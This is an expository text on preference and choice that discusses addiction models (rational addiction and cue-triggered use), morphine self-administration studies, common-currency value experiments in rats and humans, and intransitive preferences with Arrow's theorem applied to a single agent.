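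Hungry people may choose unhealthy food for next week because hunger makes them care less about later consequences. Skrynka and Vincent (2019), in *Hunger increases delay discounting of food and non-food rewards*, found that hunger made people much less willing to wait for a larger amount of food. The effect was about a quarter as large for rewards other than food. In the example with the healthy and unhealthy options, a person choosing in advance values the healthy one at 225 and the unhealthy one at 200, before both are multiplied by β. If hunger led the person to count the second period at only 70 per cent, these values would fall to 165 and 170, and the person would prefer the unhealthy option. Skrynka and Vincent did not test choices like the one in Amsterdam. If hunger has the same effect there, it changes the preference itself, and a hungry person who orders chocolate for next week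 may not be mistaken about how it will taste.

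## People who work for a drug they report no pleasure from

When a hungry person orders chocolate for next week, we can't tell from the order whether they expect to enjoy it. Asking them may not settle it, because what people say about pleasure may not match what they choose. Lamb, Preston and colleagues (1991), in *The reinforcing and subjective effects of morphine in post-addicts*, measured how people felt after injections of morphine and whether they would work to get them. At the lowest dose, people worked for the injections but reported no pleasure from them.

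### Working for 3.75 milligrams

The study had five volunteers, all with a history of injecting heroin. Once each weekday they could earn an injection of morphine or placebo into a muscle, and each dose was available for one week. Each injection took 3,000 presses of a lever. A light came on briefly after every 100 presses, and after the last 100 it stayed on for 15 minutes and the volunteer got the injection.

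| Dose of morphine | Did it keep people pressing? | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| none (placebo) | no | (used for comparison) |
| 3.75 mg | four of the five | no difference from placebo |
| 7.5 and 15 mg | all five | inconsistent effects |
| 30 mg | all five | liked the drug and identified it as "dope" |

The volunteers rated how much they liked the drug, filled in a questionnaire that includes a euphoria scale, and said whether they had received a drug and which one. At 3.75 mg their answers did not differ from those they gave on placebo, so they did not reliably notice that they had received anything. Lamb and colleagues conclude that the results are a problem for theories that people take opioids for the euphoria. The light doesn't explain the pressing, because it also came on in the placebo week.

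Five people are enough to show that someone can work for a drug without reporting pleasure from it. Pressing a lever 3,000 times can't be an accident, and the same people stopped working when the injection was a placebo. The study is much weaker evidence of how common the pattern is. Four of the five volunteers showed it, and even if they had been a random sample of people with their history, that result would be compatible with a true share anywhere between about 28 and 99 per cent.

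The ratings are the weaker half of the evidence, because the claim depends on finding no difference. In a simple paired comparison of five people, the average difference is significant at the 5 per cent level only if it is at least about 1.24 times the standard deviation of the individual differences, so the study could easily have missed a faint pleasure. A volunteer might also have felt slightly more comfortable after the injection without attributing this to a drug.

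It is also unclear whether the pressing expressed a preference. Lamb and colleagues did not run an outcome devaluation experiment, which would have tested whether the volunteers stopped pressing once morphine lost its value. The volunteers may have pressed out of a habit that the drug had strengthened, without expecting anything from the injection. If so, the study shows that a drug can reward behaviour without noticeable pleasure, but it doesn't show that people preferred something they did not like.

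### Saying that one likes a drug and saying that one wants it

The measures that Lamb and colleagues describe concern how the injection felt. A volunteer could have sincerely said, "I want the next injection, although it doesn't do much for me." That stated want would match the volunteer's choice, and only the report of liking would differ from it. The study is therefore evidence against using reports of pleasure to predict choice, but it doesn't show whether people can report what they want.

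Reports of wanting also conflict with behaviour, usually in the opposite direction. According to figures cited in Bernheim and Rangel's *From neuroscience to public policy* (2005), 70 per cent of smokers in 2000 said they wanted to quit completely and 41 per cent stopped for at least a day to try to quit, but only 4.7 per cent stayed off cigarettes for more than three months. However, a smoker can sincerely want to go without cigarettes in the coming years and also want one in the next few minutes. Some may also say they want to quit because they think they ought to.

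Economists have traditionally distrusted stated preferences, partly because embarrassment can keep people from admitting what they enjoy. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of pornography, which accounts for a large part of internet use although few people publicly admit to enjoying it. Reports of regretted drug use are harder to explain by embarrassment, or by regret that came only later, because some describe the moment of use itself. One man described rushing out of his house to find heroin while knowing that this would be disastrous for him. But he described the episode afterwards, and a person who regrets something may wrongly remember having known better at the time.

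Some addicted people also act on what they say. They check into locked clinics, or take disulfiram, a medicine that makes them feel very ill if they drink alcohol. These choices conflict with their choices to drink or use drugs, so an economist who ignores what people say and infers preferences only from choices still finds conflicting preferences.

Rolls defines a reward as anything an animal will work for, so 3.75 mg of morphine was a reward for four of the volunteers, regardless of what they said about it. His account of the brain also suggests how they could have worked for the drug without having any pleasure to report. The orbitofrontal cortex, which he thinks computes the value of rewards, connects to language regions, and this allows people to describe their feelings. Rewards guide actions by another route, through the anterior cingulate cortex. A small dose might affect the second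 route enough to guide action without affecting the first enough to produce a report, though this would need a direct test.

### How drugs might sensitise "wanting"

The psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed in 1993 that repeated drug use sensitises the brain's dopamine system. This increases "wanting" in the technical sense, which is the person's attraction to the drug and the signals that accompany it. "Liking" does not grow in the same way and often falls as the person develops a tolerance, so on this theory people can pursue a drug more intensely while enjoying it less.

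Bernheim and Rangel explain how this could happen, starting from experiments in which monkeys learned that a signal preceded a reward. At first, the monkeys' dopamine system responded when the reward arrived. After some training it responded to the signal instead, and more strongly when the reward was larger. If the experimenters then increased the reward, the system responded to the signal and again to the unexpected extra. Eventually the response to the signal grew to match the new amount. Bernheim and Rangel interpret this response as a forecast of pleasure in the near future.

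Addictive drugs interfere with the forecast because they release dopamine directly, in addition to any release caused by pleasure. Suppose a food gives 10 units of pleasure. The forecast rises to 10 and stops there, since the food is no longer surprising. If a drug gives the same pleasure but also directly releases dopamine equivalent to 30 units, the forecast rises to 40. Further experience doesn't correct it, because each dose has the same direct effect.

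In Bernheim and Rangel's account, the person has one set of preferences and a faulty forecast of pleasure, and errs like a hungry shopper who misjudges next week's appetite. They deny that the two processes are competing sets of preferences. Berridge does not regard "wanting" as a forecast of pleasure. In his theory, the attraction is a separate motive that can remain after the person has corrected every false expectation.

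The salt experiment also suggests that the two accounts describe different processes. Bernheim and Rangel's forecasting process can adjust to a change only after further experience. But the rats with a new salt appetite approached the salt lever before they had tasted salt in that state, so something other than an old forecast must have attracted them.

Most of the evidence for separating "wanting" from "liking" comes from rats. According to Bernheim and Rangel, amphetamine injected into the nucleus accumbens made rats want a reward more without increasing their facial signs of pleasure, and massive damage to the dopamine system left those signs intact. The human evidence they had in 2005 was more limited, consisting of three studies in which drugs that block dopamine did not change how much pleasure people reported from amphetamine or nicotine. These results support the claim that "liking"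 doesn't depend on dopamine, but they don't show that "wanting" grows with use.

To show that in people, researchers would have to measure wanting and liking early in someone's drug use and again later. Lamb and colleagues' volunteers already had a history of heroin use, and the study had no comparison group without one, so we can't tell whether earlier heroin use was the reason they worked for such a small dose.

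Relapse rates provide indirect evidence that sensitised "wanting" depends on signals. American soldiers who were addicted to heroin or opium at the end of the Vietnam War relapsed much less often than other young men with addictions. Bernheim and Rangel think a plausible reason is that the veterans met fewer reminders of drug use at home. But they had also left a war, and heroin may have been harder to get. Drug use can't automatically cause sensitisation, since only about 15 or 16 per cent of people who try cocaine become addicted within ten years.

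### Rational addiction

The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy thought that a single, stable preference ordering could explain addiction. In Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, a person's utility at a given time depends on three things:

u(y, c, S)

Here c is current use of the addictive good, y is everything else the person consumes, and S is a stock that represents past use. The stock grows with use and wears off at a rate δ, so in the simplest version its rate of change is c − δS. This is a state-dependent utility function in which past use is the state. The person's ranking of combinations of y, c and S never changes, but the value of another dose changes as S does.

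The person also foresees these effects. The full price of a dose is its market price plus the value of the harm it will do to future health and earnings. For Becker and Murphy, someone is potentially addicted if using more now leads them to use more later. In the version of the model they solve, this happens when

(σ + 2δ) × a > b

The number σ measures how heavily the person discounts the future, a measures how much a larger stock raises the value of another dose, and b measures how quickly the extra harm grows as the stock gets larger. Suppose a = 1, b = 0.5 and δ = 0.1. If σ = 0.1, the left side is 0.3, so the person isn't potentially addicted. For a less patient person with σ = 0.4, the left side is 0.6, so that person is potentially addicted. Becker and Murphy's model is consistent with the common view that people who care less about the future are more prone to harmful addictions.

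Tolerance is consistent with the model, even though past use makes the drug less satisfying, because the value of a dose depends on how much better off the user is with it than without it. Suppose an occasional user has a utility of 0 without the drug and 5 with it, while a heavy user has −10 without it and −2 with it. The heavy user is worse off in both cases but gains 8 from a dose, compared with 5 for the occasional user. The heavy user could therefore truthfully report feeling bad after every dose and still have good reason to take the next one.

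This does not explain Lamb and colleagues' result, because they compared the ratings for morphine with those for placebo. If a dose changes how a person feels, the comparison should show it even when the person feels bad in both cases. Becker and Murphy could reply that utility represents what people choose and need not be a feeling. The volunteers' reports would then not contradict the theory, but the theory would describe their willingness to press 3,000 times without explaining it.

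The model is better at explaining some patterns that seem irrational. A strong addiction can have an unstable level of use, above which a person uses more and more and below which they drift towards abstinence. People with similar preferences may therefore end up as heavy users or abstainers, with few in between, and a divorce or job loss can push someone over the threshold. Becker and Murphy also conclude that people with strong addictions have to quit abruptly if they quit at all. Repeated failures to quit are harder to explain, because a person who foresees everything should not keep planning to quit and then changing their mind.

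### Use triggered by cues

Bernheim and Rangel (2004), in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, start from the view that drug use among addicted people is frequently a mistake. In their model, a person in a "cold" mode chooses what they prefer, which can include taking the drug, while a person in a "hot" mode takes it regardless of their preferences. Past use and cues such as a bar or old friends make the hot mode more likely. The person knows this and tries to manage it.

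In their 2005 paper, Bernheim and Rangel simulate the model one week at a time. A person can go out and be exposed to the drug, stay at home, or enter rehabilitation. Staying at home halves the probability of entering the hot mode, and rehabilitation guarantees abstinence for that week. As addiction deepens, the weekly probability of unwanted use rises to at most 80 per cent for a drug resembling heroin and 25 per cent for one resembling cigarettes. Bernheim and Rangel chose these numbers to produce plausible behaviour and did not measure them in users.

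At the maximum for heroin in the model, someone who stays at home and tries to abstain has a 40 per cent chance of using the drug each week. If that chance stays the same, the probability of four weeks without the drug is 0.6⁴, or about 13 per cent. For someone who goes out, the weekly chance of using is 80 per cent, so the probability is 0.2⁴, or less than 0.2 per cent. The model can therefore explain why people sincerely try to quit and usually fail, and why they pay for treatment that takes the choice away.

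In the model, people with little addiction often take the drug on purpose rather than by mistake. As addiction deepens, they begin to stay at home and then to enter rehabilitation, but people with the most severe addictions largely give up trying to abstain and seldom do either. An observer who saw only that someone took heroin couldn't tell whether the person was in the hot mode or had decided that abstaining was no longer worth the effort.

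### A policy on which the models disagree

Suppose a person buys a $60 dose in four weeks out of ten. The government is considering a ban on advertising and shop displays, which would cost this person $4 a week through higher prices for other goods.

In Becker and Murphy's theory, the person buys the drug because in those four weeks it is worth more to them than $60, perhaps $100, even after subtracting the future harm. They have already decided to buy it and don't need a display to remind them, so the ban leaves their purchases unchanged. It also makes them $4 a week worse off.

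On Bernheim and Rangel's theory, the same purchases could all happen in the hot mode. Suppose that in the cold mode the person values a dose at only $20 after subtracting the future harm. Each purchase then loses them $40. If the ban halves the probability of entering the hot mode from 0.4 to 0.2, the weekly benefit is

(0.4 − 0.2) × 40 − 4 = $4

So the two theories lead to opposite recommendations about the ban, even though the person buys equally often before it in both cases. This assumes that the person's cold valuation is the one that counts for welfare, and whether it should is a separate question.

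A tax would not help this person under Bernheim and Rangel's theory. A tax of $20 per dose would not prevent purchases in the hot mode, so the person would pay another 0.4 × 20 = $8 a week, unless the tax led them to avoid cues. Bernheim and Rangel point out that other behavioural theories support such taxes. If people use drugs because they give too little weight to later harm, as in the model of the immediacy effect from the snack experiment, a tax can correct for this by raising today's price.

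A defender of rational addiction could reply that cues are part of the state too. Seeing a display might raise the value of a dose from $20 to $100 for the next hour, just as hunger raises the value of food. The person would then be choosing correctly both times, and a single state-dependent utility function could reproduce all the purchases in the example.

The locked clinic is a better test of this reply. If a craving really makes the drug worth more, a person who expects cravings should want the drug to be available when they come. In the clinic they may still have cravings but can't satisfy them. The reply can explain why some people might go there to avoid cues. But according to Bernheim and Rangel, people often enter because they expect cravings and want to control their actions. The revised theory would have to explain why they pay to give up an option they will value highly.

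Still, someone without a hot mode might also check into a clinic to restrict their future choices, if they know that they give too much weight to immediate pleasure. Unlike that explanation, Bernheim and Rangel's model predicts that cues change behaviour even when the price and timing of the drug stay the same. *A Foundation for Cue-Triggered Behavior* presents a later model of cue-triggered reversals, which rests on tests that combine choice data with other kinds of data. Combining them seems necessary here too, since purchases alone could fit either theory.

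### Prices, payments and self-control

Addicted people respond to prices, which seems to count against a hot mode in which they take the drug regardless. Chaloupka (1990), in *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, estimated that higher prices would reduce smoking among current smokers, and found that younger and less educated people gave less weight to the future consequences of smoking. Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1991), in *Economics of Drugs*, concluded that a permanent fall in prices after legalisation would probably increase drug use substantially, especially among young people and people with low incomes. According to Bernheim and Rangel, users even cut down when they expect prices to rise.

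Payments can have a similar effect. Heishman, Schuh and colleagues (2000), in *Reinforcing and subjective effects of morphine in human opioid abusers*, let people work for either morphine or money. They identified the lowest and highest doses that each person would work for, then offered those doses again with the payment raised to $2 for each completed set of responses. People worked less for the lowest dose but not for the highest. Contingency management, a treatment that rewards patients for staying off drugs, depends on a similar trade-off. If a voucher is enough to make someone abstain, it is hard to argue that they could not help taking the drug.

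Bernheim and Rangel can reply that people respond to prices in the cold mode, when they decide whether to use the drug on purpose, go to a bar or enter treatment. In their heroin simulation, a 1 per cent price rise reduced consumption by 0.97 per cent, even though people in the hot mode ignored the price. So evidence that addicted people respond to prices overall doesn't refute the model. In their cigarette simulation, though, the response to prices was close to zero, which they consider probably too low.

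Contingency management fits this reply if patients use the prospect of a voucher to plan ahead, for example by avoiding people who sell the drug. It would fit less well if a payment worked during a craving. Researchers could test this by showing people a drug cue and only then offering an unexpected payment to abstain. On a strict reading of the model, anyone already in the hot mode would take the drug despite the offer.

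If the payment worked, cues could still create a desire the person doesn't have when calm. Suppose the drug is worth $20 to someone in the cold mode and a cue adds an urge worth $100. They will buy the drug for $60, because it is now worth $120 to them. If buying it also means losing a $70 voucher, the total cost is $130 and they will abstain. Bernheim and Rangel's description of the brain allows for this, because in it the outcome depends on how strong the impulse is and how well the person can bring other considerations to mind. Their hot mode simplifies this by making the impulse win every time.

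## Animals that need two things at once: whether different drives are weighed on one scale

A person who gives up a drug for a voucher has somehow compared a craving with a payment. An animal that is both hungry and thirsty faces a simpler problem of the same kind. If food lies in one direction and water in the other, it can't go both ways at once. In 1975 the biologists David McFarland and Richard Sibly argued that competing motives must therefore converge somewhere before they reach the muscles, at what they called the behavioural final common path. Researchers in several fields have gone further, claiming that the brain weighs all needs on one scale of value, or in a "common currency".

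### Where competing motives meet

The physiologist Charles Sherrington introduced the term "final common path" in 1906 for the last point in the nervous system that can switch between two incompatible movements, as the philosopher David Spurrett explains in *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*. A dog cannot walk on a leg while scratching itself with it, so the signals for the two movements have to compete before they reach that leg. Bending an arm needs only a simple automatic link that relaxes one muscle while another contracts, but tying a shoelace without falling over takes coordination at a much higher level.

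McFarland and Sibly applied the idea to whole activities. Spurrett (2014), in *Philosophers should be interested in ‘common currency’ claims*, gives a cautious version of this kind of argument, that a bottleneck makes it more likely that a unified representation of value helps decide what the animal does. Shizgal and Conover (1996), in *On the neural computation of utility*, cite McFarland and Sibly in making the stronger claim that an animal can choose in an orderly way only if it represents the utility of everything it might pursue on a single dimension.

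The bottleneck alone does not support the stronger claim, because there are ways to settle the competition without comparing values. Some reflexes could override others in a fixed order. An animal could also switch between broad modes such as resting, foraging and fleeing, and a robot could look up the winner in a table. Spurrett gives the example of the giant sea slug, which eats almost any animal matter it meets, including the eggs of other slugs. While it lays its own eggs, it releases a hormone that stops its mouth from moving, so it avoids eating them without having to compare the value of a meal with the value of its offspring.

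In another sense, every animal has a common scale, because we can construct one from its choices. Suppose we record whether an animal eats or drinks at every combination of hunger and thirst. We can assign 1 to what it does in each state and 0 to the alternative, then say it always chooses the higher number. This works for any mechanism, including the sea slug's hormone, so it doesn't show how the animal chooses. Spurrett distinguishes a scale that describes a pattern in an agent's choices from one that helps produce them. McFarland and Sibly's argument shows that something must determine what the animal does, but only experiments can show whether it does so by comparing values.

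Some experiments have looked for values close to the final common path. *The Descent of Preferences* (Spurrett, 2018) describes work by the neuroscientist Paul Glimcher and others in which monkeys chose between targets by looking at one of them. Before a monkey moved its eyes, activity in the brain cells for each target varied with the juice or water that the target was likely to bring. A later study found that such cells also reflected the value of social rewards. So something like value is present in monkeys near the point where incompatible eye movements compete, but this doesn't show that the same is true when the whole animal has to choose between eating and drinking.

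### Choosing between sugar, salt and brain stimulation

Rats will work for electrical stimulation of certain places in the brain, even if it means missing their only chance to eat that day. The stimulation meets no bodily need, so Shizgal and Conover could use it as a standard for measuring rewards that do. They placed an electrode in the lateral hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain. One tube carried liquid into the rat's mouth, and another drained its stomach to keep it from filling.

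The rat chose by touching one of two empty drinking spouts. Touching one triggered a squirt of strong sucrose solution, and touching the other triggered a burst of electrical pulses. The sucrose stayed the same, while the number of pulses varied between two-minute trials.

Shizgal and Conover show the results for one hungry rat choosing between sucrose and bursts of stimulation. It almost always took the sucrose when the bursts were weak and switched to stimulation when they were strong. The two were about equally attractive at 43 pulses. The rat worked for bursts of 34 and 38 pulses when no sucrose was available, but gave them up when it could have sucrose instead. A single fixed threshold for accepting stimulation therefore cannot explain its choices, but two thresholds could, with the higher one applying when sucrose was available.

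Combining the rewards gives better evidence of a common scale. The rat gave up plain sucrose for 48 pulses of electrical stimulation, but it took 68 pulses to make it give up sucrose paired with a burst of 43. Shizgal reports in *On the neural computation of utility* that five of six rats preferred such a combination to the same stimulation alone. To make these choices, a rat would have to combine the values of sucrose and stimulation, because a separate threshold for each would not determine how it should treat the pair.

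Conover and Shizgal (1994), in *Competition and summation between rewarding effects of sucrose and lateral hypothalamic-stimulation*, likewise conclude that rats can evaluate the two rewards in a common system and combine them. The values may not add exactly, however. Sucrose was worth about 43 pulses to the rat described above. If value were proportional to the number of pulses, the combination would be worth 86, but the rat gave it up at 68. Either the rewards add only partly, or value grows faster than the number of pulses. For example, if value grew as the number of pulses to the power 1.5, 68 pulses would be worth almost exactly twice as much as 43. We would need a separate measure of how value grows with the number of pulses to tell which explanation is right.

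Conover et al. (1994), in *Effects of sodium depletion on competition and summation*, replaced the sucrose with a 0.9 per cent salt solution, a tenth as strong as the one that had disgusted Robinson and Berridge's rats. Rats gave up bursts of stimulation to get the salt solution only after a diuretic had depleted their sodium. Their willingness to work for stimulation alone did not change. The shortage had therefore raised the value of salt but not of stimulation, and the two rewards still added together.

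A full stomach lowered the value of sucrose. Rats chose between a burst of stimulation and the same burst with sucrose. One rat preferred the combination throughout a 30-minute session when its stomach tube was open, but lost this preference by the end of the session when the tube was closed. Two other rats came to prefer stimulation without sucrose. Rats drank about 30 ml on average in these sessions, a very large meal for a rat. Their willingness to work for stimulation alone hardly changed.

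Shizgal and Conover conclude that the brain adjusts the value of each taste to the body's needs before putting the values on a common scale. If a sodium shortage acted after the values of salt and sucrose were already on that scale, it could not raise one without raising the other. The κ model of the salt lever needed a separate factor for each appetite for the same reason. Shizgal and Conover leave it to future experiments to test whether a sodium shortage raises the value of salt but not of sucrose.

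These results are consistent with the experiments in which rats had to taste a food while in a new state before they changed how much they worked for it. The rats here tasted the salt solution whenever they chose it, so they could have learned its new value within a few choices. The salt experiments were not extinction tests, so they can't show that touching the spout was a goal-directed action.

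### Value signals in the human brain

In 2012 Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher reviewed brain-imaging studies that looked for a common scale in people. In Spurrett's summary, activity in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, rose with the size of monetary gains, the expected value of uncertain sums and the discounted value of delayed ones. Studies that used food, drinks, consumer goods, pain or social reputation found consistent results. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* argues that people choose the option with the highest expected value, and that value lets them trade such different goods against each other.

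*Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* questions whether there is a common currency but accepts much of the evidence for one. It reports that the striatum and a region at the front of the brain respond to the subjective value of money, smells, tastes, faces and natural scenes. In one study it cites, activity in part of the frontal region tracked the rate at which people exchanged money for the sight of attractive faces.

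However, a signal in one region may not reflect a single scale. A scanner averages over many neurons, so separate groups of cells for food and money could look like one signal if they lay close together. *Common Sense in Choice* (Shuster and Levy, 2018) partly addresses this problem. People chose between a safe option and a lottery, which they either saw or heard. A computer program trained to read the value of lotteries from brain activity when people saw them could also do so when people heard them. This suggests that the brain uses a shared code for the value of seen and heard lotteries, but it doesn't show that hunger and thirst share one.

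Shuster and Levy also found value signals in the visual and auditory areas, each specific to its own sense. If several regions carry such signals, finding one that tracks all kinds of reward doesn't show that people's choices depend on it. People also pay more attention to valuable things, so some of the activity may reflect attention. To show that choices depend on a signal, researchers would have to change the signal and see whether people's trade-offs changed as predicted.

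Researchers also risk assuming the single scale they set out to find. *Representations of Value in the Brain* describes a single scale of value as a central axiom of economic models and as mathematically necessary for consistent choice. But consistent choices guarantee only that a scale can describe them, not that the brain contains one. According to Spurrett, the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argue that evidence about the brain has no bearing on economics. They have a point if preferences are just patterns in choice. But whether drives and learned preferences compete inside an animal is partly a question about the process behind its choices, and brain evidence can help answer it.

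### Would evolution favour a common scale?

The philosopher Kim Sterelny argued in his 2003 book *Thought in a Hostile World* that most animals can manage with drives alone. *The Natural History of Desire* (Spurrett, 2015) sets out his argument and replies to it. Sterelny reasons that predators and prey gain by deceiving an animal, whereas the parts of its own body all benefit from its survival, so its internal signals of need should be reliable. A built-in hierarchy can settle conflicts between drives. He therefore asks what an animal would gain by acting on a preference about drinks when it could act on its thirst.

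Suppose an animal has a thirst of 6 and a hunger of 5, and can make one of three trips. If each unit of water is worth as much as the animal's thirst and each unit of food as much as its hunger, the trips have these values:

| Trip | Water | Food | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| waterhole | 4 | 0 | 6 × 4 = 24 |
| seed patch | 0 | 4 | 5 × 4 = 20 |
| fruit bush | 3 | 3 | 6 × 3 + 5 × 3 = 33 |

A hierarchy can be a fixed ranking, in which thirst always comes before hunger. This works badly when the animal is starving but only slightly thirsty. With a thirst of 1 and a hunger of 10, the waterhole is worth 4 and the seed patch 40, but the animal still goes to drink. Spurrett objects that an animal with a fixed ranking can't trade a little of one good for a lot of another.

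Sterelny's view is more plausible if the strongest drive wins. The starving animal then goes to the seeds, as it should. The animal in the table goes to the waterhole, and it can eat once it has drunk enough. To choose this way, an animal must compare the strength of its hunger with the strength of its thirst, so it already has a common scale of urgency, but it has no scale for comparing what each trip will bring.

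Spurrett's first reply is that signals inside the body are less reliable than Sterelny thinks. Artificial sweeteners activate the receptors for sugar, and the response of salt receptors depends on how much sodium is already in the body. But unreliable signals harm both animals that follow their strongest drive and animals that calculate values. Suppose there is no fruit, and the animal in the example misreads its thirst as 4. Either way, it now chooses the seeds and loses 4 points. Better sensing would also help both kinds of animal, so this reply weakens Sterelny's premise but gives little reason to prefer values to drives.

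Spurrett's second reply is much stronger. Even with perfect signals, a need can have several remedies, and one action can serve several needs. An animal that follows its thirst to the waterhole gets 24, but would have got 33 from the fruit bush. Alternating between trips for water and trips for food doesn't make up for this, because one trip to the waterhole and one to the seeds bring 4 units of water and 4 of food, while two trips to the fruit bush bring 6 of each.

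This advantage depends on how much water and food the fruit provides. If the bush offered only 1 unit of each, it would be worth 11, and following the strongest drive would again be best. Calculating values also uses energy, because it requires brain tissue. If this subtracts 1 point per trip and choosing the fruit adds 9, the calculation is worthwhile only if fruit is available on more than one trip in nine. Spurrett accepts this kind of limit. He claims that evolution will favour preferences when their benefits outweigh their disadvantages and it has a way to produce them.

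Suppose the fruit is out of season and a visit to the waterhole carries a 1 in 100 risk of death, which counts as a loss of 1,000 points. The expected loss is 10, so at a thirst of 6 the waterhole is worth 14 and the seeds 20. An animal that compares values waits until its thirst passes 7.5, where the two options are equal (4 × 7.5 − 10 = 20). An animal with only hunger and thirst goes too early because it ignores the danger, but if fear always came first, it would never drink.

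Sterelny could add a fear of the waterhole with a strength of 7.5 and let the strongest drive determine what the animal does. The animal would then behave exactly like one that compares values, without calculating anything. But the two would behave differently at an equally dangerous waterhole that provides 8 units of water. Going there is worthwhile once thirst passes 3.75, yet the fearful animal still waits until thirst passes 7.5. At a thirst of 6, it gives up a trip worth 38 for one worth 20.

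We could let the fear adjust to how much water each place provides, but then it would function as an expected value, even if we still called it fear. Similarly, Spurrett thinks that he and Sterelny may disagree less than they seem to, because a drive that responds to both needs and opportunities would do what he thinks preferences do.

They also use the word "preference" differently. For Sterelny, preferences represent goals and are used in planning, so they resemble the learned preferences behind goal-directed action. He thinks that humans, and perhaps a few other species, have them. For Spurrett, preferences only rank the available actions by how good they are in the present situation. They could be inborn, and an animal could have them without any idea of what its actions lead to. If Spurrett is right, many animals have reason to compare expected values, but it doesn't follow that they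 need a separate system of learned preferences.

The earlier experiments suggest one disadvantage of learned values. If the animal has eaten the fruit only when it wasn't thirsty, and learned only what the fruit is worth as food, it will value the trip at 15 and go to the waterhole instead. An animal whose thirst made the smell of juicy fruit attractive might do better. This would be a reason for evolution to keep both drives and learned values, with drives acting immediately near food and learned values guiding longer trips.

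### From one choice to one ordering

An animal may compare actions on a common scale whenever it acts without necessarily having one stable preference ordering. The scale only has to rank the actions competing at that moment. A stable ordering must also give the same ranking whenever the animal is in the same condition, regardless of which options are available or which response it is about to make.

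Shizgal and Conover's method could help test whether animals weigh different drives on one scale. Suppose a rat that needs both food and sodium values sucrose as much as 43 pulses of brain stimulation and salt solution as much as 40. If it uses one scale, it should take the sucrose when offered both liquids. If it reliably took the salt solution, no single ordering would fit its choices among all three rewards, though it might still have compared two values each time.

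How strongly an animal prefers one option to another can also depend on what else is on offer. Spurrett notes that the brain tends to represent quantities relative to a changing baseline, and that adding poor options can shrink the represented difference between good ones. For example, if the signal for each option is its share of the total value, options worth 10 and 8 produce signals of 0.56 and 0.44. Adding an option worth 6 lowers those signals to 0.42 and 0.33. The ranking is the same, but the gap narrows from 0.11 to 0.08, so noise in the signals will lead the animal to choose the worse of the two more often.

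An animal may also use a common scale for only some of its choices. Spurrett suggests that an animal could rank its foods in fine detail but switch between foraging and other activities without using values. An observer could then work out the food ranking accurately and still be unable to predict when the animal would stop eating.

Balleine's full rats, which kept pressing a lever for pellets but made less effort to collect them, show how an animal could compare its options on one scale without having a single value for each outcome. Suppose grooming is worth 5 to such a rat. At the lever, pellets have a learned value of 8, so the rat presses. At the magazine, fullness has reduced the pull of the pellets to 2, so the rat grooms instead of pushing the flap. It acts on the larger number each time, but pellets rank above grooming at the lever and below it at the magazine. We could restore a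 single ordering by treating pellets in the two places as different outcomes. That ordering would fit both responses, but we could not use it to predict which of them would change once the rat had eaten.

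## Choosing by several motives at once: when no single ordering exists

The rat ranks pellets differently in two different places, the lever and the magazine, but people can lack a single ordering even when they compare the same three options in one place. The mathematician Kenneth May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that utility theory often fails to describe people's preferences even approximately, because people judge by many criteria at once. The decision theorist Peter Fishburn reports that 62 college students in May's experiment compared three hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time.

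| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | very intelligent | plain | well off |
| y | intelligent | very good looking | poor |
| z | fairly intelligent | good looking | rich |

Seventeen of the students had circular preferences, and all seventeen preferred x to y, y to z, and z to x. No utility function fits these answers, because u(x) would have to be greater than itself.

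Each attribute gives a consistent ranking of the partners. Intelligence ranks them x, y, z, looks rank them y, z, x, and wealth ranks them z, x, y. But x is better than y on intelligence and wealth, y is better than z on intelligence and looks, and z is better than x on looks and wealth. A student who always prefers whichever partner is better on two of the three attributes will therefore prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x. Fishburn traces this pattern to the Marquis de Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that majority voting can produce such a cycle even when every voter is consistent.

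All 17 circles went the same way. If the students had tossed coins, the chance of that would be about 1 in 65,000, because each circle would be equally likely to go in either direction. The number of circles is about what coin tossing would produce. Three comparisons have eight possible sets of answers, and two of those are circles, so we would expect 15 or 16.

The students may not have counted attributes, though. Suppose that for each comparison a student thinks of one attribute at random and chooses by it. The chance of May's circle is then (2/3)³, or 8/27, and the chance of the reverse circle is 1/27. Among 62 such students we would expect about 18 circles in one direction and two in the other, so we can't tell from the number of circles alone which method the students used. Such students would answer consistently two times out of three despite having no overall ordering. Rubinstein and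 Segal (2012) point out more generally that random procedures for choosing among three options produce consistent choices fairly often. We therefore can't conclude from a small number of circles that people have a fixed ordering and make occasional mistakes.

A later experiment, *Transitive Mate Preferences*, gives less support to May's result. Participants chose repeatedly between pairs of potential partners, and models with transitive preferences fitted their choices better than models that allowed circular ones. The two results are compatible because the strengths of May's three partners offset each other unusually neatly.

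### Hunger, thirst and safety as voters

Otto von Bismarck, in a remark that Vienneau (2009) quotes, compared the squabbling souls inside him to a republic. We can take the comparison literally and let an animal's motives vote. Suppose an animal can go to one of three places, which differ in how much food, water and safety they offer:

| Place | Food | Water | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| field | 6 | 0 | 3 |
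| riverbank | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| hedge | 0 | 3 | 6 |

The order from best to worst is field, riverbank, hedge by hunger alone; riverbank, hedge, field by thirst alone; and hedge, field, riverbank by safety alone. The field beats the riverbank on two of the three motives, hunger and safety. The riverbank likewise beats the hedge on hunger and thirst, and the hedge beats the field on thirst and safety.

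An animal that followed these votes would always have a reason to move on from wherever it was, and it would lose energy by doing so. Economists call the human version a money pump. Marginal Revolution's *Popularizing Arrow's Theorem II* (2010) points out that a shop could take all the money of a customer with circular preferences by charging for one exchange after another.

It could avoid walking in circles by comparing two places first and then comparing the winner with the third, but then it would always go to the place it considers last. If it starts with the field and the riverbank, it ends up at the hedge, and if it starts with the riverbank and the hedge, it ends up at the field. The economics blogger Robert Vienneau rejects pairwise voting as a model of a divided agent for this reason in *Faustian Agents* (2010).

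### Arrow's theorem inside one agent

The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1950 that replacing majority rule with a better voting method does not remove the problem. His theorem concerns any method of combining rankings, so the rankings can belong to motives as well as to voters. Given at least three options and at least two motives, no method can meet all of these conditions:

- The method works for every possible combination of rankings by the motives.
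- Its result is always a complete and transitive ordering.
- If every motive ranks one option above another, so does the agent.
- The agent's ranking of two options depends only on how the motives rank those two.
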